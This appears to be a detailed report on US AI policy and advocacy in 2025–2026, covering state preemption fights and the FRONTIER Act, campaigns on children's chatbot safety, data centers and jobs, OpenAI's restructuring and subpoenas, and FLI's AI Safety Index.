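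EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order. It argues that only Congress could override state AI laws as Trump wants, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

In 2026 the argument in Congress shifted to what states should get in return for preemption. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wanted more oversight, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties for AI companies with a three-year ban on state regulation of how companies develop models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American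 AI Act* (2026), the sponsors argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all objected. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

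Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. As its text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows, the bill's duties grow with a developer's size:

- A large developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
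- A very large developer has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. An organization licensed by the Commerce Department must also assess whether its safety measures are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The audit therefore checks whether a company keeps its promises, and the assessment whether they are adequate. In an emergency, the commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model, a power with no equivalent in SB 53. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals. Disobeying an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

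In return, states could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would keep their powers over children's safety, their own use of AI, and how other businesses use it. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal act.

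Opponents of a state law would say that "new" in the clause covers any duty the federal act doesn't contain, while the state could reply that it covers only duties created after the act. Whistleblower protection isn't among the three areas, so California's protections might survive. A state might also be able to forbid the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done, because that is a safety standard rather than a disclosure, audit or reporting rule, though companies would surely challenge such a law.

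ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the bill's preemption and to its lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by September.

### The case for one national rulebook

Supporters of preemption, some of whom also support strong regulation, have good arguments. AI models cross state lines. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* gives the example of a model trained in Ohio, used in Arizona and refined in Massachusetts. A developer that cannot build a separate model for each state must follow the strictest rule everywhere, so California's legislators can in effect regulate people who never voted for them. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce partly to deal with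 such conflicts, and R Street's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance and Federal-State Division of Powers* argues that Congress should use that power rather than leave the matter to presidents.

The second concern among supporters of preemption is cost. A company has to study each state's definitions and deadlines even if it changes nothing, and a large company can afford that more easily than a startup. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, quoted in Reason, thinks a patchwork of state laws would be expensive and still fail to protect consumers. Supporters add that the money and time lost to conflicting rules would help China catch up.

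Federal agencies also know more about some dangers because they have classified intelligence on biological weapons and foreign hackers, which a state emergency office lacks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has usually preempted state technology laws to prevent conflicting rules, restrain outlier states, or use federal expertise. But it found that Congress doesn't typically do so without a federal replacement, which the moratorium lacked.

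For frontier AI, expertise is a much stronger argument for federal preemption than cost. Only three states have frontier AI laws, the laws are worded similarly, and California and New York exempt startups from most of the requirements. State rules vary more on chatbots, hiring and other uses of AI, and the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those rules in place.

Opponents reply that states can test ideas before Congress adopts them. CSIS describes states as laboratories for AI legislation, and the FRONTIER Act's audits resemble those Illinois had already approved. State laws can also protect against a weak federal regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, a commerce secretary who disliked regulation could write weak rules, and states could not make up for them with their own.

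### The letter of September 16

Twenty organizations and five individuals made three minimum demands in a letter to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer, which ARI (2026) published. The House bill was not the subject of the letter, but it shows how far apart the sides were.

| Demand | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|
| The government, not companies, sets binding safety standards | Partly met: the Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but companies choose their own risk thresholds |
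| Mandatory, independent audits | Largely met for large developers |
| A federal floor that states may exceed | Not met on disclosure, audits and incident reporting |

The signatories included the Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project. Common Sense Media, Design It For Us and the Institute for Family Studies, which work on children and families, also signed. The other organizations were Common Cause, CommonDefense.us, Consumer Reports, Demand Progress Action, Economic Security Project Action, Humans in Control, Issue One, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the Tech Oversight Project. The individual signatories were Alex Bores, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Girish Sastry of Guidelight, and the AI researcher Alexander Turner.

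Consumer and family groups signed a letter warning of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", language that the Pro-Human AI Declaration had avoided six months earlier. To keep these groups together, the letter left out any call for a pause or a ban on superintelligence. No union signed, and neither did PauseAI or ControlAI.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for the AI industry*). They take control in January, when every unpassed bill from the old Congress lapses, including H.R. 9925. Trahan is already preparing a new version. She released a summary on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

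In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for Transformer the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) expects a stronger bill to pass in the first few months of 2027. He predicts it will set strict safety standards, make companies test their most powerful models and get them approved, and override fewer state laws than the FRONTIER Act would. If Democrats end up with 56 Senate seats, they will need only four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

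His colleagues were less sure two days later. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) quote a party insider who told them, "There is no plan." They describe one group of Democrats who would start by making existing state disclosure rules national, another close to the safety groups' demands, and progressives who want moratoriums and protection for workers.

In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, Huddleston and Gardner (2026) at Cato treat the results as important for existing policy debates, apart from any role AI played in the voting. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (December 7), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the election could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

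Federal privacy law is a discouraging precedent. Both parties have wanted one for years, but disagreement over preemption has blocked recent bills, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Democrats would also need Trump's signature, because overriding a veto would take many Republican votes. Hashim thinks the election losses and softer opposition from AI companies could persuade Trump to sign. But Trump has wanted preemption from Congress since 2025, so he can demand it in exchange for signing, and Democrats would then have to decide how many state laws to give up.

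## Campaigns on children, data centers and jobs

Even politicians who want to override state AI laws usually exempt those about children, as both Trump's 2025 order and the FRONTIER Act do. Campaigns on everyday harms have advantages over a campaign about superintelligence. They can point to a child who died or a power bill that went up. Courts, town councils and unions already know how to handle such complaints. These harms also affect a great many people, though they may never have thought about AI policy.

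| Issue | People harmed | Usual remedy | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | A named child and the family | Lawsuits over unsafe products; state child-safety laws | Bereaved parents and Common Sense Media |
| Data centers | Neighbors and electricity customers | Zoning, local votes, utility regulation | Residents' and environmental groups |
| Jobs | Workers in a particular trade | Strikes, contracts, labor law | Unions |

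### Children and chatbots

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT coached him before his suicide, according to Briefly's *This proposed California ballot initiative aims to protect children*. Both families relied on ordinary law about dangerous products and wrongful death, so they didn't have to wait for a legislature to write rules for AI.

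Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, as did Adam's father, Matthew. Six weeks later its chairman, Josh Hawley, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. It would make chatbot companies check users' ages and keep minors away from AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. The next day Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI had added parental controls a month earlier. Nobody can say what led to these changes, because the companies faced lawsuits, pressure from senators and a federal inquiry at the same time, but the parents were involved in most of these efforts.

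In the fall of 2025, California Governor Newsom signed the less restrictive of two chatbot bills, SB 243, and vetoed the other, AB 1064, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with users who talk about suicide, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Families can sue over violations. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that this might amount to banning children from using chatbots at all.

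In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, blamed technology companies and promised to try again. A week after the veto, the group filed a ballot measure with much of the same wording. Californians can pass laws by popular vote, so the measure did not need the governor's signature.

OpenAI responded with its own measure. It largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026), and under the terms of both measures, whichever got more votes would prevail. A campaign between the two would have been expensive, and voters might have had trouble telling them apart. On January 9, 2026, the two sides merged their proposals. The joint measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages and banned simulated romance with children and advertising aimed at them, according to Common Sense Media (2026). It also would have required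 yearly independent safety audits. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* that the partnership would help the company build the public trust it needed to operate.

Other child-safety groups objected that the measure would shield AI companies from liability, and one advocate warned in LAist that changing it later would require a two-thirds vote of the legislature. In February the partners put the measure on hold and turned to lawmakers instead. OpenAI pledged $10 million to a coalition supporting that effort, and at least two groups left when they learned of OpenAI's funding.

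On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires safety plans. A company must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and may be liable if it does nothing. Bauer-Kahan co-authored the bill, and OpenAI supported it.

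Common Sense Media deserves much of the credit, since the threat of a ballot measure gave OpenAI a reason to bargain. The advocates who opposed the merger also got something they wanted, because later legislatures can amend SB 1119, which matters when the products change every few months. But the law regulates children's use of chatbots without the broad restriction on access that Newsom had vetoed.

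AI safety groups have joined these campaigns but not led them, mainly through FLI's declaration and Encode's lobbying for age checks. Child-safety groups have supported them in return. Mothers Against Media Addiction backed SB 53, and Common Sense Media signed the September letter against preemption.

### Data centers

Residents can usually do more than petition against a planned data center, because a local body must approve the site. In September 2025 hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, where a developer wanted a zoning exemption for a billion-dollar project. More than a hundred spoke, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m. The township imposed a six-month moratorium, and the developer later withdrew, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. The same article cites a count by the news site Heatmap that developers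 canceled more than 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, about 40% of the projects that faced any.

By June 2026 more than 800 groups in 49 states were fighting some 1,500 planned data centers. Spotlight PA (2026) describes the opposition as many separate fights that only look like one movement from a distance. Opponents often complain about electricity prices, with good reason, since utilities sometimes pass the cost of new power lines and plants on to all customers. They cite water use most often, but data centers use little water compared with farms or factories.

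Politicians of both parties responded. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, announced restrictions on data centers in August 2026. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor ran advertisements attacking his opponent for suggesting that the state could become an AI hub, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to turn the local fights into national AI policy. Their AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214 and H.R. 9442) would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country. Work could resume only after Congress had passed laws that:

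- make the federal government review and approve AI products before release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public;
- keep data centers from raising power bills or harming the environment, give nearby communities a veto, end subsidies and require union jobs.

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Requiring approval before release would be much stricter than anything in California's SB 53.

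AI safety groups' open letters helped supply the argument for the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The draft quotes the 2023 pause letter at length and cites the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Few earlier uses of the letters are as easy to trace. At least 12 state legislatures had similar proposals, but Sanders was one of the few sponsors to argue from AI safety, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Most of the bill's organized support came from outside the AI safety groups. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that more than 200 environmental groups have called for a national moratorium.

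The bill has not advanced so far. On July 1 it had little support in Congress, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said a moratorium could ration access to digital services. Brad Carson of Public First Action found the bill useful as a threat that could make moderate regulation look attractive. He warned the White House that if it offered only limited rules and they failed, "plan B is Bernie at the moment", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

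The opponents then had their biggest success at the ballot box. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio, and went against the industry on 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In Piqua, Ohio, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported a Meta data center. Edgewater, Florida, voted to add a data center ban to its city charter.

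Local organizers won these votes, and AI safety groups mostly did not take part. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan volunteer group, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) points to Black environmental organizers who had been fighting such projects for years.

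The measures were mostly in places where opponents had already organized, so a score of 40 to 1 doesn't mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. But opposition isn't confined to those places. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data center in their own community, and 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The 56% figure is high for an issue that ranked low among public worries in mid-2025, but it probably overstates how much the issue mattered to voters, since people agree more readily that an issue matters when a pollster names it. Super PACs and candidates also campaigned on data centers, and an opponent nicknamed the losing Republican in South Carolina's Senate race "Data Center Darline".

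State officials may do more than the local votes to restrict data centers. Gina Hinojosa, who unseated Texas governor Greg Abbott, campaigned for a data center moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Abbott had ordered a halt to data center permits in September. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine also want a pause. For the first time since 1996, Democrats took control of the Georgia commission that regulates electricity prices. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

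In Washington, several House Democrats renewed the call for a national moratorium two weeks after the election, at an event hosted by the environmental group Food & Water Watch. Two of them were newly elected, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, and Trump, who wants more data centers, could veto it.

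### Jobs

Hollywood's writers and actors made AI a bargaining issue before most legislatures had considered it. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in May 2023 and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA in July, over pay and streaming income as well as AI. Both unions could stop production, which gave them leverage that open letters lacked.

The writers' contract lets them use AI if the company agrees, but a studio cannot pay a writer the lower rewriting fee for reworking an AI-generated script. The writers did not win a ban on training AI with their scripts, and the contract left that dispute open. Actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and to be paid for them. SAG-AFTRA's video game performers later struck for almost eleven months to get similar protections.

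A contract covers only its bargaining unit, and the union has to defend its terms at each renewal. Most American workers have no union. Unions have therefore also sought legislation, with mixed results in California. In 2024 Newsom signed AB 2602, a bill sponsored by SAG-AFTRA that voids vague contract clauses letting a company replace a performer with a digital copy. In 2025 he vetoed SB 7, the labor federation's bill to stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people.

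In Congress, Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner have proposed that the government track job losses from AI. The figures would be useful, but collecting them would not prevent those losses.

Unions have found it harder to agree on a general demand than child-safety groups, which can ask for an age limit, or neighborhoods, which can ask for a moratorium. Depending on the job, workers may want higher pay for using AI, limits on surveillance, a say over new tools, or no AI at all. The labor journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI in the spring of 2026 that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, probably couldn't give a clear answer on what AI policy the federation wanted.

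Safety groups had no real part in the strikes. The unions joined them later, when SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047 in 2024 and California's labor federation supported SB 53. Public concern about jobs is broad enough to make a larger alliance attractive. In the In These Times article *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, organizers from the immigrant and workers' rights group Make the Road Action say voters they canvassed in 2026 consistently raised utility bills, lost jobs and AI-assisted immigration enforcement. The organizers have an interest in presenting these as one cause, but their account suggests voters connect the issues more easily than campaign groups do.

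### Who is missing from "safety"?

Some AI ethics researchers think the safety movement shouldn't lead any such alliance, because its idea of harm leaves out too many people. *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, argues that safety groups and companies treat loss of control and biological weapons as catastrophes but classify racism as mere "bias". Silva and Oduro quote FLI's Max Tegmark, who said in 2023 that other issues would stop mattering once everyone was extinct. They also cite scholars who trace the movement's ideas about intelligence back to eugenics.

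To test their claim, they used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics research. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none mentioned Black communities.

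The authors acknowledge that their definitions produce part of this result. They assigned most work on social bias in language models to ethics, so few papers about race could count as safety. They also did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing a deadly epidemic could fall outside the 11%. A better test is the vocabulary of the 254 papers that focused on race, which the authors coded separately. Only three described racial harm in terms of safety. Some of the others found that safety tools themselves did damage, for example when toxic-language filters worked badly for speakers of African American English.

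The paper measures research, which is a poor guide to what campaigners do. Only 28 of the safety papers dealt mainly with controlling AI, deceptive models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which are the subjects safety groups talk about most. But the charge does apply to some of the laws those groups have won. A hiring system that unfairly rejected Black applicants for years would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, whose definition covers only large-scale harm from a single incident.

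Safety advocates reply that extinction would also kill everyone ethics researchers want to protect. This explains why they give it priority, but it doesn't help someone an algorithm has rejected for a job, and it persuades only people who think the danger is real. Andy Masley, a writer who worries about advanced AI, adds that many ethics critics built their case on the belief that language models aren't very capable, which he says current models have made outdated. He is right about capability, but a capable model can still discriminate.

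Groups have also responded through the causes they choose. Encode has worked against deepfake pornography, and FLI's declaration covers everyday harms. These positions bring the camps closer, though publishing a list of principles takes less commitment than spending money and political favors on a discrimination bill.

### Allies with different aims

Wider alliances give the small AI safety movement some protection from political attacks, as well as more votes. In an essay on attacks by Trump's advisers, Leicht observes that Republicans could safely blame "AI safety" because the party had no senators who identified with it. Dismissing fears about jobs or children's mental health in the same way would have started a fight inside the party.

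Masley nevertheless thinks that the backlash against data centers is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he stresses his uncertainty. His main reasons are:

- When a poll let opponents explain themselves in their own words, very few gave reasons connected with the dangers of advanced AI.
- Developers can move a blocked project elsewhere. A state that banned data centers for a year might delay AI progress by five to ten hours, according to an estimate he cites from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.
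- Blocked sites mostly run existing models for customers. The few campuses that train frontier models carry on.
- Voters may see a construction ban as the toughest position on AI, and politicians who support one may feel that they have done enough.

He also says that safety advocates should not repeat false claims about water to win support. If people discover that a group exaggerated a simple statistic, they have less reason to trust the group about superintelligence.

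The first of these points is disputed. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats fights over land as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. Both could be true, because people uneasy about AI in general may still give the reason a zoning board will accept. The estimate of a few hours' delay applies to one state acting alone, and the November results make action by several large states more likely. Masley also makes an exception for a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy. The Sanders bill includes both the moratorium and the export controls.

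Other safety advocates fear that the bill would tie their cause to the left and make Republican votes harder to get. Some of its supporters do have larger plans. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) welcomes the local protests as the start of a working-class movement against technology billionaires. Conservatives are recruiting at the same protests. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, one local organizer learned during her own event that Amy Kremer, the head of its co-host Humans First, had helped to organize the January 6 rally in 2021. The organizer tried to steer reporters back to the data center. At a joint march in London in February 2026, a safety supporter complained that most of the speeches were generic left-wing attacks on big technology companies.

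In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) worry that local objections to data centers, though legitimate, distract from the wealth and political influence of the companies that own them.

Politicians can also satisfy one group in an alliance and ignore the rest. The House has already passed a bill to shield consumers from data centers' energy costs (CBS News, *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*). If the bill becomes law and works, many people who voted against data centers will have less reason to care what companies build inside them.

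## Legal challenges to AI companies and monitoring of their promises

Outsiders have no vote on how an AI company trains and releases its models, but they can try to hold it to its promises. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, observes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim to work for the benefit of humanity. These claims differ in legal weight. Google DeepMind's is a line on its website, while OpenAI wrote its promise into a charity's founding documents, which state officials can enforce.

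### What OpenAI's nonprofit was to give up

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It raised $130.5 million in donations, then decided in 2019 that it needed far more. The nonprofit set up a company that could take investors' money, kept control of the company, and capped what investors could earn. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which would also govern AGI if OpenAI built it. Sam Altman told Congress in May 2023 that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

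In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business and have a public benefit corporation run it. Directors of this type of for-profit company must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and pay for charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

Two state attorneys general had the power to intervene. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered there, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets in his state. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, after news of the plan came out.

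Two coalitions lobbied the attorneys general. One, a group of California foundations, unions and civic groups later named EyesOnOpenAI, focused on OpenAI's charitable assets. More than 50 organizations asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect up to $300 billion of those assets, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. The other, Not For Private Gain, was more concerned about who would control the technology. More than 30 people signed its letter of April 17, 2025, including Geoffrey Hinton and nine former OpenAI employees, Fortune reported.

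Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make AGI go well for the public, whoever built it, so no sum of money could make up for the nonprofit losing control of a leading AI company. The letter also warned the two attorneys general that they would lose power. They could enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the public, but only shareholders could sue the directors of the new corporation, and shareholders would usually want more profit. The letter asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI explain how the plan served its legal purpose, and to block the plan.

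Encode and a group of former OpenAI employees also filed amicus briefs (arguments from people who aren't parties to a case) in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk wanted the court to reverse OpenAI's restructuring. In May 2026, a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to an article republished by Encode. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

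### The final terms

On May 5, 2025, eighteen days after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Not For Private Gain (2025) replied that this might be a step in the right direction but that OpenAI had given too little detail. In August the two coalitions and The Midas Project, a watchdog group, published another letter, in which more than 100 people and organizations called for greater transparency (Encode (2025)). Jennings and Bonta agreed in October not to object, after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions.

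| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the business | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the corporation's directors; can veto safety and security decisions |
| What directors put first | The mission | A balance of mission and profit | The mission on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
| Investors' profits | Capped | No cap, according to press reports | No cap |
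| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the cap | Reportedly worth $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

The conditions are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a similar Delaware document. The corporation's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must report publicly on its mission every year, and its senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

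The April letter had listed six safeguards that the plan put at risk. By the coalition's later account, two survived: a board with a majority of independent directors, and a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first. Two survived in part: the priority given to the mission and oversight by the attorneys general, which now apply mostly to safety and security. The profit cap and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI were lost. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan but still contrary to the charity's mission.

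Campaigners deserve only part of the credit for OpenAI's change of plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to pressure from Jennings and Bonta and doesn't mention the coalitions. Jennings had begun her review six months before the April letter, and OpenAI also faced a separate threat from Musk's lawsuit. But the coalitions gave both officials a detailed legal case and public support for using their powers against a company that California wanted to keep in the state.

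### What critics say is missing

The nonprofit's power to appoint directors means little if the same people sit on both boards. When the deal closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors were also directors of the corporation. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. The Not For Private Gain coalition also regretted that the mission doesn't have to come first when OpenAI lobbies governments. It worried about the nonprofit's right to extra shares as well. That right takes effect only if the corporation's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favor speed over caution.

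Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The closest it came was in November 2023, when its board fired Altman, but he was back within five days after employees and investors revolted.

A year after the deal, critics graded OpenAI's compliance in an *OpenAI Report Card*. The conditions required a second director serving only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline. The critics called this the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. They also suspected the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face hack that July. But Not For Private Gain had said in 2025 that appointing a new independent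 director with relevant expertise would show good faith, and Christiano fits that description.

The deal also enriched the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It has become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### The subpoenas

OpenAI had complained that Musk was sponsoring a false account of the restructuring. In 2025, as part of its legal fight with him, it subpoenaed groups that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin received two subpoenas that August, one addressed to Encode and one to himself (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). On August 19, a man with legal papers came to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and sole employee of The Midas Project. Johnston's group had published The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report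 on the company's history (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Futurism reported that NBC News had counted at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas. One was the San Francisco Foundation, which had led the petition to Bonta.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. The company wanted to know whether the groups had conflicts of interest or links to its competitors, and Kwon said that having a sheriff's deputy deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, according to The Decoder. Asking about Musk's money was reasonable in a case against Musk, and the question was easy to answer. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI "man I wish", and his group had been even harsher about Musk's own AI company.

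Johnston says that OpenAI's demands went well beyond funding to include all of his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. A conversation with a congressional office seems unlikely to reveal who paid for The Midas Project, and handing it over could make people less willing to talk to the group again.

Johnston also said that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project because of news reports about the subpoena, a serious problem for such a small organization. Encode fared better, as Calvin's account of the episode went viral that October and brought the group more attention than it had ever had.

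### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

Scorecards are a way to press AI companies without going to court. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition of a report that grades leading AI companies about twice a year. Its stated aim, according to a shorter version from the institute, is to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards.

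FLI's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment: tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders check them.
- Current harms: safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks: the company's written rules for identifying and reducing risks.
- Existential safety: plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people.
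- Governance and accountability: legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing: openness about models, incidents and lobbying.

Most of the evidence is public, such as company reports and journalism. FLI also sends companies a survey, which five of the nine completed this time. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the domains they know best, and each decides how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averages their grades for each domain, then averages the domain grades. It keeps each expert's grades confidential.

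| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
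| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

The large gaps in the table mean more than the small ones. OpenAI fell 0.02 points short of the 2.3 it needed to keep its C+. One expert's scores could account for that, and the panel had gained a member since the previous edition. But the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is too wide to explain this way.

Much of that gap reflects how much companies publish. FLI acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure, so a bad grade may partly reflect secrecy. A good grade doesn't show that a model is safe, because FLI also says it has to assume official company reports are true, and it can't judge how well a company protects its models from theft when companies rarely reveal that. Mistral told Axios that the Index also penalizes companies that publish their models for others to adapt, because those companies' customers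 add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

The graders aren't neutral either. Axios noted that several are prominent advocates who worry about advanced AI. One is Sneha Revanur, whose group Encode receives money from FLI, campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and received one of the company's subpoenas. FLI says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, but a company with a low grade could reasonably dispute that. Two of the indicators also reward companies for cooperating with FLI, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing its 2025 statement on superintelligence.

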